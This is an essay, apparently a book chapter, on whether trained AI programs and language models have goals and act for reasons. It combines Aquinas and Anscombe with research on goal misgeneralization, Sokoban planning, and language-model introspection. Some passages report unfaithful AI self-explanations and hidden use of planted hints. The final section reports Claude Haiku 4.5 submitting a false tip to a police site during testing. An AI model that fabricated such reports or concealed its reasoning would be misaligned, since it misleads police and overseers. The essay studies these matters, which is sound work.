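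Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, gives a better reason to rank the chess computer low. Ward says a system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, and also to the extent that it adapts robustly in a range of general environments to achieve coherent goals. He regards the two statements as essentially equivalent, but they give different results for a chess computer. It is very useful to describe the computer as wanting to win, but it can't adapt to events outside the game, such as a power cut.

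### Whether prediction can replace knowledge

Searle and Dretske treat the source of a goal as decisive. Searle's reason is that the machine's meaning belongs to its users, and Dretske's is that the machine did not learn to do what it does. Bennett and List think the source does not matter if the behaviour needs the right kind of explanation. Dennett did not rule out things that have designers either, though he later used a thing's purpose to decide what it believes. Aquinas would ask whether the thing that moves knows its goal, regardless of where the goal came from.

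Successful prediction does not answer that question. Someone watching an archer could predict the arrow's flight by supposing that the arrow wanted to hit the target, and the prediction would come true because the archer knew where the target was. Prediction from the intentional stance can therefore be evidence of knowledge, as it is for List, but it cannot replace knowledge, because it can also succeed when the knowledge belongs to something other than the thing being predicted.

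The engineer, not the thermostat, knows the goal. The strip responds to the present temperature, and somebody chose the contact's position. Nothing in the device is aware of the warm room it helps to bring about, so its movement is not even imperfectly voluntary.

The chess program differs from the arrow because its programmer did not aim each move and may be too weak a player to have found it. The program works out during the game that taking the knight would lose a rook. Unlike the clock, it also has a tendency that belongs to the whole machine, since silicon has no inclination of its own to win at chess. It even relates means to ends, which Aquinas thought no sheep could do. It may, however, lack something simpler that he thought sheep had, the apprehension of something as good. The scores it gives positions partly fill this role, because they determine which positions it plays for. But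 if a high score means "good" only to the programmer, the program calculates how to reach an end it does not know.

The rats pressed less for a food once they had come to dislike it. The chess program's moves would also change if a programmer reversed the signs in its scoring formula, making it play to lose, so the scores do control what it does. But the program would not change the formula itself, however many games it lost.

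## Game-playing programs that acquire goals in training

A program trained by reinforcement learning, unlike the chess program, changes as it plays, and nobody writes it a formula for judging positions. It tries moves and receives a number called a reward after each one, and a training procedure adjusts it to make moves that led to more reward more likely. After enough practice, it may play well in ways its programmer could not have described. It may also come to pursue a goal its programmer never intended, and then it is harder to say whose goal it is.

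### Three squares in a corridor

A simple example is a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, from left to right. A program starts at A and can move left or right. Moving into C earns a reward of 1 and ends the round, and no other move earns anything. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9, a figure engineers call the discount.

A program can learn by storing an estimate of the reward that each move from each square will lead to. All the estimates start at 0. After each move, the program replaces the estimate for that move with the reward it has just received plus 0.9 times the highest estimate for the square it has reached. The first time it goes from A to B, nothing changes, because the estimates for B are still 0. When it goes on from B to C, it receives the reward and stores 1 for moving right at B. In the next round, moving right at A leads to a square whose highest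 estimate is 1, so the program stores 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The estimate for moving left at B reaches only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because that move leads back to A. A program that picks the move with the highest estimate will now always go right.

A second program learns a model of the corridor instead. It records which square each move leads to and what reward it brings, and it calculates the value of each move each time it chooses. It gets the same values and also goes right, so nobody could tell the two programs apart by watching them.

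Now suppose the reward for entering C drops to 0. Both programs receive this information but get no more practice. The second program corrects the entry for C in its model. The first can't use the information, because it stored only how good each move was, not what made it good.

| | Moving right at A | Moving right at B |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs after practice | 0.9 | 1 |
| Stored values, reward now 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
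| Recalculated values, reward now 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first program still goes right. The second no longer has any reason to.

Dolan and Dayan's review of research on animals and people, *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), gives two conditions for goal-directed behaviour. The behaviour must reflect knowledge of how the act is related to its consequences, and the creature must want the outcome at the moment of choice. Dolan and Dayan associate habits with stored values and goal-directed behaviour with a model, though they regard these as two ends of a spectrum. The rats that pressed a lever less after coming to dislike the food behaved like the second program. Rats can also press more when they come to need what the lever used to deliver. In one experiment, thirsty rats pressed a lever for salty water when they did not need salt. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, they pressed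 more than rats that had earned plain water, even if the lever delivered nothing. A record of how well pressing had relieved their thirst would not explain this difference.

The test works only if the creature registers the change. If nobody had corrected the second program's model, it too would have kept moving right and appeared to act from habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar mistake in psychology in *The evaluation of devaluation*, where a weak attempt to spoil a reward can make goal-directed actions look like habits.

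The first program has its 0.9 because going right was rewarded in the past, and the 0.9 makes it go right, which is roughly what Dretske required of an action. But nothing in the program represents C as its destination. The second program does represent C and goes there because its model records a reward for C, so it has a goal in the simplest sense, whereas the first has only a learned response.

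### The coin that moved

In the video game CoinRun, a figure starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers, to play the game from the picture on the screen. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The 100,000 computer-generated training levels had different layouts, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps of training, the program reached the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the program still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

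*CoinRun* (2023), a repetition of the experiment, suggests that the coin had little influence on the trained program's behavior. The trained program got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A program that chose at random between moving right and jumping right got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin was often in its way. The trained program's small advantage may come only from its skill at staying alive.

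Almost nothing in the program's training distinguished the coin from the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the program became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another repetition of the experiment, in which scattering the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the program to collect them wherever they were.

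The original program's goal is not obvious, because "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "go right" would all have earned the same reward during training. To distinguish the last two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The program reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. But the network also had a part that estimated future reward, which had helped to train the part that chose the moves. This estimate was highest when the figure was touching the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. So the part that chose the moves favoured going right, the part that estimated reward favoured the wall, and neither favoured the coin.

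In another of their experiments, a program learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89 percent of the runs they counted. One could say that it had been looking for something yellow all along, or that until the test there was no fact about whether it was looking for something yellow or for a diagonal line. Davidson's question about whether the dog was barking at an oak or at the oldest tree in sight raises the same difficulty.

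A third program earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was worth picking up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the program went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it already had. The program treated keys as worth getting for their own sake, while its designers saw them as a means to opening chests.

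### Whose end it was

The designers wanted the program to get the coin and rewarded it only for that. Its tendency to go right came from where the coins were placed in the training levels, so the designers did not set it the way an engineer sets a thermostat's target. They could have prevented it by moving a few coins.

But a goal isn't the program's own just because the designers didn't intend it. A badly made clock may gain ten minutes a day, against its maker's wishes, without aiming to be early. For going right to be the program's goal, the program would have to aim at it, not merely do it.

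Langosco and colleagues proposed measuring this by comparing how likely a goal-seeker would be to take a given path with how likely a device would be to take it. A device, in their sense, follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. To check the measure, they constructed paths across a 20-by-20 grid. The measure gave a probability of more than 99.9 percent that a path belonged to a goal-seeker when it led efficiently to the goal's former location, and about 7 percent when it wandered at random until it met a familiar route.

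This resembles List's view that something is an agent if treating it as one best explains its behaviour. However, the corridor program with stored values would probably pass as well, since it heads for C from wherever it starts. The measure identifies behaviour that leads to a destination, whether or not anything inside the program represents that destination. Langosco and colleagues used "goal" for a kind of behaviour and did not claim that their programs had learned to search for ways of achieving a goal. To find out whether a program had learned to search in this way, somebody had to look inside a network.

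### Arrows on a Sokoban board

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a board of eight by eight squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play Sokoban well. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no procedure for looking ahead, so it might have learned only a large collection of reactions.

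Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues guessed that a program with a plan would keep track of whether it was going to push a box off a given square, and in which direction. They recorded the numbers and the program's later moves during 3,000 games, then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that uses a weighted sum of a square's 32 numbers to predict the next push from that square. In 1,000 further games, this probe predicted the pushes far better than one that used only the picture of the board. A second set of probes did the same for the program's own steps.

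When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network began with a short route that would not work and replaced it with a longer one, or switched a box to a different target. Its plans also became more accurate when the researchers made it stand still for five steps before its first move.

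Bush and colleagues also tested whether the numbers influenced what the program did or only reflected it, as a speedometer reflects a car's speed without affecting it. They designed levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. The program normally took the short one. They changed its numbers so that the squares on the short route carried the pattern for "never", and the start of the long route carried the pattern for the direction they wanted. When they altered its walking plans in this way, the program took the long route and still solved the puzzle in 90 to 99 percent of levels, depending on the layer. With random patterns of similar strength, it did so in 28 to 34 percent. Changing its plans for a box worked less often, in 56, 73 and 81 percent of levels for the three layers, compared with at most 32 percent for random patterns.

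These results are better evidence of a plan than a correct prediction would be. The climber's wish loosened his hands by unnerving him, and the idea of some other crime might have done the same. But when researchers changed the numbers in the Sokoban network to represent a different route, the network took that route much more often than it did after random changes of similar strength. The network's designers had also not assigned the numbers any meaning, so researchers had to discover what they represented. Searle's objection that a computer's symbols mean something only to its programmers and users is therefore harder to apply here than to the chess program, whose programmer decided that nine points stood for a queen.

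Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out how a network of this kind makes its plans. It stores future pushes in particular parts of its memory, and learned connections extend each route one square at a time. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take its place.

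Bush and colleagues changed only the Sokoban program's route. It still put boxes on targets, and their experiment did not test whether it would stop if doing so no longer earned a reward. It probably would not, because nothing on the board would show that the reward had gone. The second corridor program had an entry for the reward that somebody could correct. The Sokoban program relates means to an end, but that end seems to be built into the way it plans.

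### Reading a goal before the act

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a program that learned to reach a goal square without stepping in lava. Unlike the CoinRun network, the program was a decision tree, a branching series of tests that a person can read. The researchers could see from the tree that the program would fail if the goal or the lava moved, and when they tried this, it got stuck.

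Other researchers studied language models, which are networks trained to continue a text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a model moving around a grid had a rough internal map of it, with the approximate positions of itself and its goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a language model programming tasks that each listed two to four steps, such as checking whether a list contained any palindromes. They found 122 small components, called attention heads, whose output contained the next step. Given only this output from shortly before the model began to write the step, a separate run of the same model could describe the step correctly about nine times in ten. When the researchers inserted the output into a program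 in a different programming language, the model usually carried out the same operation in different words, which showed that the output represented the operation rather than its exact wording.

The heads went on encoding the step while the model wrote it, although a network of this kind cannot carry a single state forward through such a long text. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps going back to the instructions, compares them with what it has written so far, and works out again what remains. When they changed what a wider set of 250 heads read in the instructions, the model switched to the other task about 94 percent of the time. They conclude that the model has a goal if a goal only has to be explicitly represented whenever it causes behaviour, but not if it has to be a single state that lasts until the job is finished.

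The second definition seems better. A forgetful shopper who has to reread his list in every shop still intends to buy butter. The model's reliance on its instructions shows where its goal came from, and on Aquinas's view a goal can come from someone else and still guide a voluntary act.

### Whether such programs act for reasons

Philosophers disagree about how much of this amounts to agency. Butlin argued in 2022 that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, because programs trained by supervised learning also learn to respond to what their inputs indicate. Such a program learns from examples that come with the right answers, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". Its answer to one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next, whereas the corridor program's move to B puts it within reach of C. Reinforcement learning favours outputs because of what they lead to, and Butlin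 concluded that only systems trained this way are agents.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) assumes that agency has several forms and argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal one. Butlin also argues that systems that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". On this view, both corridor programs could be minimal agents, but only the second could go right for a reason.

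One objection is to the minimal form. The post *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* compares calling a trained program an agent to a detective calling a suspect "criminal" before finding any evidence. It recommends the neutral word "policy" for whatever training produces, until somebody discovers that it plans towards a goal represented inside it. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) similarly holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model the outcomes of its possible actions. By either standard, the corridor program with stored values is not an agent, and there is no good evidence yet that the CoinRun program is one. Neither standard conflicts with Butlin's claim about programs that search ahead. The Sokoban program seems to meet both standards, although nobody gave it an explicit model.

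The chess program also searches ahead, using rules that its programmer wrote. If searching ahead with a model is enough for acting for reasons, the chess program acts for reasons without having learned anything, which Dretske would not accept. If learning is also necessary, we need to know what it adds to a program that already calculates the consequences of its moves. One answer is that learning can make a program's goal depend on the program's own successes and failures. Training gave the CoinRun program a tendency that nobody had chosen, but that tendency was not a response to reasons.

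Another objection is that a reason must count in favour of an act from the agent's own point of view. The Sokoban program may step left because this will let it push a box upwards. That explains the step by its place in the program's plan, as Anscombe explained the pumping by its place in the poisoning. But the man at the pump also thought that killing the chiefs was worth doing. Whether the program values solving the puzzle depends on whether the way training shaped its planning amounts to a preference, and probing the program for planned routes does not test that.

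### Where Aquinas would place them

Aquinas ranked living things by whether they carry out a movement, acquire the form that prompts it, and set its end. The CoinRun program does the first two, at least within its game. It jumps when it does because an enemy has appeared on the screen, much as a sheep runs because it has seen a wolf.

However, a thirsty sheep perceives the water it is walking to. The CoinRun program ran past the coin and through the wall, so it is hard to name anything that it perceived and was trying to reach. In this respect its run to the right is more like a stone's fall than a sheep's walk. Its jumps may be different. The program might register an enemy as something to avoid, which would resemble the sheep's imperfect knowledge, or it might only have learned to jump when a certain pattern appears on the screen. The coin experiments cannot show which of these is true.

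The corridor program with stored values resembles Aquinas's bird, which gathers straw without knowing that the straw is useful for a nest. Both respond in a way that serves a purpose they do not grasp. But the bird at least perceives the straw it goes to pick up, while the program at A registers only its own location.

Like the chess program, the Sokoban program relates means to ends, which Aquinas reserved for rational creatures. But nobody has shown that it can stop pursuing a result once that result has lost its value, as the rats could when they came to dislike their food. Aquinas's grades put the two abilities in one order, with the sheep below the man. The program and the rat do not fit that order, because the program plans further ahead but the rat can change what it pursues.

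None of these programs proposes its own end in Aquinas's sense. The philosopher Sripada argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a 2026 talk, that none could. Reinforcement learning needs a reward fixed in advance, and the program cannot learn a different one because the reward is the standard by which it learns. In Sripada's example, an agent rewarded only for cheese may choose grapes by accident or through ignorance, but not if it knows what each choice will bring and makes no mistake. Random choices would only make the agent less predictable, and a second reward for choosing among first rewards would also have to be fixed in advance. Sripada concludes that such an agent is not truly responsible for what it does, and that neither would people be if they learned this way.

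The CoinRun program shows that a trained program may pursue something other than its reward, so knowing what a program was rewarded for is not enough to know what it will pursue. This does not refute Sripada, who was talking about agents that estimate future reward accurately. The CoinRun network's estimates did not take the coin into account.

Aquinas held that people do not choose their last end, happiness, but set themselves lesser ends as they work out what happiness consists in. By that standard, a program with a fixed reward could still have ends of its own, provided the reward left it enough to work out. The Sokoban program can decide which box should go to which target, but it is like a physician who chooses a treatment and, as a physician, never asks whether to aim at health. To propose an end in the full sense, the program would have to consider whether solving the puzzle served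 some further purpose, and be able to leave the puzzle unsolved if it did not.

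## Language models asked what they are doing and why

A language model, unlike the Sokoban program, can answer when someone asks why it is doing something, so Anscombe's test seems to apply to it directly. But it learned to write from text in which people explain themselves, so it could produce a plausible explanation even if it were false. To check an answer, researchers have to compare it with what happened inside the model.

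A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. In each layer, one component brings in information from other tokens and another processes the result. The model uses the final list to score every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. It then adds one of the likely tokens to the text and repeats the process.

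These numbers are hard to interpret because a single artificial neuron often takes part in several unrelated tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore built a second network that roughly copies the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The copy uses 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. The researchers traced which features influenced which on the way to an answer, then tested the result by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model. The tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which show what the model can do but not how often it does it.

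### A rhyme chosen before the line

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model produces one word at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote towards "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. In the carrot poem, changing the planned word worked only at the line break.

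The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which introduces the comparison with a starving rabbit. So one can explain "like" by what it was for, as Anscombe explained the movement of the pump handle. In Aquinas's terms, something in the model functions as an apprehended end, and the model selects means suited to it.

It is less clear how well the model grasps the relation between means and end. "Rabbit" was only a means to a rhyme, but after a first line that ended in "gentle light", the model with "rabbit" inserted wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", which does not rhyme. It worked towards the word even though the word no longer served its purpose, much as the program with the chests went on collecting useless keys. However, the inserted features may have been too strong for the rest of the model to overrule, so the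 model might not persist with a bad choice of its own. Lindsey and colleagues also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model does not always plan or their method missed some of its plans.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features computed a rough sum, near 92, and another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

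The same features appeared when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal and had to work out that the year was 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for adding 6 and 9 with features for adding 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998 instead, so the original features had helped to produce the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shaped its way of adding directly. Its answer would have been a good one if they had asked how to show that the sum is 95, but it is false as an account of what the model did. Correcting the mistake would mean changing the explanation and not the sum, so the explanation is like the detective's list rather than the shopper's.

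People make similar mistakes. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this finding with experiments in which researchers planted hints about the right answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but usually did not acknowledge them in their written reasoning.

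Neither finding refutes Anscombe. A woman can be wrong about what made her prefer one coat to another and still know, without looking, that she is buying a coat. Similarly, the model's false account of carrying the 1 does not show that it did not know it was adding. But a true answer to "What are you doing?" would not show that it knew this, because the question and the earlier text usually reveal the answer.

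### Habits that models can name

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples of a habit without describing it. Models that had learned to make risky choices called themselves risk-seeking when asked. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, whose weights anyone can inspect. After training that changed only one layer, a model with a habit of gambling described itself correctly in all its answers, and a model that wrote insecure code described itself correctly in 85 percent. Other models learned a game in which they had to get someone to say a secret word without saying it themselves. When asked in various ways which word they wanted the user to say, they gave answers that fitted the secret word 66 percent of the time when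 it was "ring" and 56 percent when it was "spring".

These models' answers may not show that they knew what they were trying to achieve in the game. Bozoukov and colleagues produced much the same answers by adding one fixed set of numbers to a model's activity, whatever the question was. A constant push towards risk could make a model choose the riskier bet and also answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. Its answer would be true but would not come from any knowledge of its choices. Similarly, a man who has had a song about Paris in his head all day may book a trip there and, when asked to name a city, say "Paris" without thinking of the trip.

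If this explanation is right, models should describe a habit less well when it appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase, because the push is then no longer constant. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes that earlier research found this decline. The explanation fits less well with an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained two OpenAI models to make choices by giving randomly generated weights to different features of the options. The models could then report those weights accurately without having seen their own choices, and a push towards a single word would not produce several correct numbers. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the models may have stored these facts about themselves during training rather than observing themselves as they chose.

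The ability is also unreliable. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) says this of models without special training, and tests a way to train models to report what they have learned. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models' statements about themselves are largely generic. Training made the models better at predicting their own tendency to agree, but it also changed that tendency.

Even a reliable description of a habit would not meet Anscombe's requirement. A woman may know that she often interrupts people yet not notice that she is interrupting someone now.

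### A planted thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026; first appeared in 2025) tested whether models can report their current state. Lindsey recorded the activity that a word such as "bread" produced in a Claude model and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activity in another conversation, which introduced the idea of bread without changing the text. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts in this way and asked whether it detected one.

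At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected idea in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything. Injecting ideas did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injected idea before writing the word for it, because afterwards it could have inferred the injection from its own text. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about something else, and only then reported an injected thought.

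For Lindsey, a report shows introspection only if it meets four conditions.

1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
3. This dependence runs inside the model and not through text the model has already produced.
4. The model registers that it is in the state before reporting it, and does not merely put the state into words.

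The last condition excludes a model that says "I am thinking about" and then "love" only because someone is stimulating the neurons that produce the word "love". Lindsey had only indirect evidence that Claude met this condition.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to Anscombe's question "Why?" Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but wrote the model's reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually answered that it had been an accident, which in Anscombe's terms is a way of rejecting the question. But if Lindsey added the concept of bread to the model's internal activity while it was reading the sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for saying it. Adding a different word, or adding "bread" after the reply, did not have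 this effect.

This result shows that the model's answer depends partly on what it had represented before the word appeared, not only on rereading the conversation. But the answer was still wrong, because Lindsey had put the word "bread" in the reply. The model took responsibility for a word that matched an idea it had, although the idea had not produced the word. Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it applies here too. People can also fail to notice when somebody has swapped their choice for something else, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026).

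### Noticing that something is odd

Later experiments with open models gave mixed results. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a version of Google's Gemma 3 detected injected ideas in 10.8 percent of trials and never reported one when nothing had been injected. They thought that training the model to refuse requests might also have taught it to deny having thoughts. When they removed the internal pattern behind refusals, the model detected injected ideas in 63.8 percent of trials, but it also reported them in 7.3 percent of trials without an injection. It both detected and named the injected idea in only 24.1 percent of trials.

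Macar and colleagues found that detecting an idea and naming it depend on largely separate mechanisms. Some features in the model's later layers favour the answer "no" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress those later features. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) also found that models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

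Singh and colleagues tested whether models were actually detecting an internal change. In some trials they changed nothing inside the model and instead told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain subject. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt manipulated me" as a third answer, the models still could not distinguish injections from prompt manipulation. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

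In August 2026 Ferrara reported that, in more than 78,000 measurements on eight small and medium-sized open models, none could tell better than chance whether somebody had altered its internal activity. In two of the models the activity did contain this information, since a simple formula that read it directly was right 75 and 95.8 percent of the time. After training for the task, one model correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. Another always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident when Ferrara had altered something.

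The most recent figures, from November 2026, are much higher, but they come from a different task. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 nine sentences, altered its activity while it read one of them, and asked which one. The model was right 89.6 percent of the time when they altered the first layer and 37.7 percent when they altered the seventh, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. A simple formula could partly locate the altered sentence even in an untrained network with random weights. This kind of alteration leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model may be able to report it without any general ability to examine itself.

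Lindsey's figure of 20 percent describes Claude models that predate Sonnet 4.5 and are now well behind the strongest models. For the field as a whole, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that models can have privileged access to their own states in some tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably.

### From inference to self-knowledge

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without watching what you do, but other people have to work it out from your behaviour. A language model may seem to have this access when it is only working things out. For example, one model could correctly identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. But when researchers asked it for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the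 setting was. It had apparently inferred the temperature from how strange the sentence looked, as any other reader could have done.

Singh and colleagues would not consider privileged access enough. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal number exceeds a threshold. Its report would be accurate and would depend on an internal state, but it would involve no more self-knowledge than a thermostat has. They also require the model to represent something about its own representations, for example that it produced an answer by guessing. To show this, researchers would need evidence of a separate mechanism inside the model, and experiments in which such a model would behave differently from one that only reacts to oddities.

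Aquinas went further and made freedom depend on judging one's own judgement. The shepherd notices that he is afraid and then considers whether his fear is a good guide. A model would come closer to doing this if it recognised that a planted hint had led it to its answer, saw that the hint was no evidence, and changed the answer for that reason. Something faintly similar happened in one of Lindsey's trials, when the model began to explain why "bread" had come to mind, found its own explanation bizarre and withdrew it.

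Anscombe's standard is different because she required the agent's knowledge to shape the act. In the addition example, the model's account of carrying the 1 did not help produce the sum. But Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a closer connection between what a model can report and what it does. They identified a small set of internal states, which they call the J-space, by estimating which words a given pattern of activity makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* (2026) describes an example in which Claude was working out how many legs a spider has. When the researchers replaced "spider" in the J-space with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Another replacement changed a rhyme Claude had planned. With the J-space suppressed,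 Claude still wrote fluently but could no longer compose rhymes.

Gurnee and colleagues then trained a model to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words like "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the J-space in those situations, and removing them undid most of the improvement. So changing what the model would say about its conduct changed the conduct, which is closer to the shopper's list than anything in the addition example.

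This is still not practical knowledge of a particular act. The word "honest" might make a model behave better in general, as a motto on an office wall might, without the model knowing what it is doing at that moment. For a stricter test, researchers could ask a model which word it intends to end a line on, then force a few words into the line that lead somewhere else. If the model rewrote the line to reach the word it had named, it would be treating the mismatch as a mistake in the performance, as the shopper does. If it changed its report to fit the new line, it would be behaving like the detective. A model might pass this test by rereading its earlier answer and following it as an instruction, so success would be stronger evidence if altering the state behind the report also altered the line.

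### Whether knowing an end requires experience

All these standards can be stated in terms of what a state does in the model. Some would object that a thing without experience cannot apprehend anything, however its states are connected. Aquinas did not have to consider this objection in question 6, because the animals he discussed could see and feel.

One argument for the objection begins by distinguishing registering something from apprehending it. While a man stands talking, his body registers and corrects every slight tilt, but he does not apprehend the tilts. The obvious explanation is that he is not aware of them. If so, a language model that was aware of nothing could register the word "rabbit" and write towards it without apprehending it.

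The opposing view explains the same case without mentioning experience. The man cannot report the tilt, reason about it or use the information for any other purpose. Philosophers call information available in these ways access-conscious, and distinguish this from phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. The J-space seems to give a model something like access, since the model can report what is in it and reason with it. On this view, a planned rhyme could be an apprehended end even if the model felt nothing. Aquinas's argument in question 6 gives this some support, because knowledge matters there for directing a movement from within. If two creatures' goals guided them in the same way, they would direct themselves equally well, even if only one had experiences.

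A defender of experience can reply that this explains the movement but leaves out the good. Aquinas's thirsty sheep has to apprehend the water as good, and the water is good for it at least partly because drinking relieves the unpleasantness of thirst. It is hard to see how anything could be good or bad for a thing that feels nothing. Gurnee and colleagues found the word "damn" in a model's J-space when it failed to suppress a thought they had told it not to have. But a state that makes a model likely to write "damn" need not be disappointment.

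One could answer that a thing can have a good without feeling it. Water is good for an oak, but the oak is a weak example because it does not apprehend the water. People also pursue ends that they do not consciously feel drawn to, as the man who ended his friendship did. He is a better example, but he was a conscious being who later noticed his resolve. John Searle held that a state can be mental only if it is the kind of state that could be conscious. The man's resolve meets this condition, but it is an open question whether anything in a language model does.

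The neuroscientific theory behind the search for the J-space holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) responded to the findings in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. They point out that a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each token, whereas the theory describes signals that travel back and forth in the brain. Anyone who thinks experience depends on those return signals can accept all the results and still deny that the model experiences anything.

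Asking the model would not resolve the dispute. Claude Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", and Lindsey could verify that a thought had been injected and what it was about, but not that it had felt like anything to the model. A model that had learned from human descriptions of intense thoughts might write the same words whether or not it felt anything.

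## A language model that sent the police a false tip

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description," and named a street it had found on the page. It had seen nobody, and the page did not describe a suspect. The model was working as an agent, meaning it could use tools such as web access to pursue a task over many steps.

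Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. The instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The tip asked the police to get in touch, but Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

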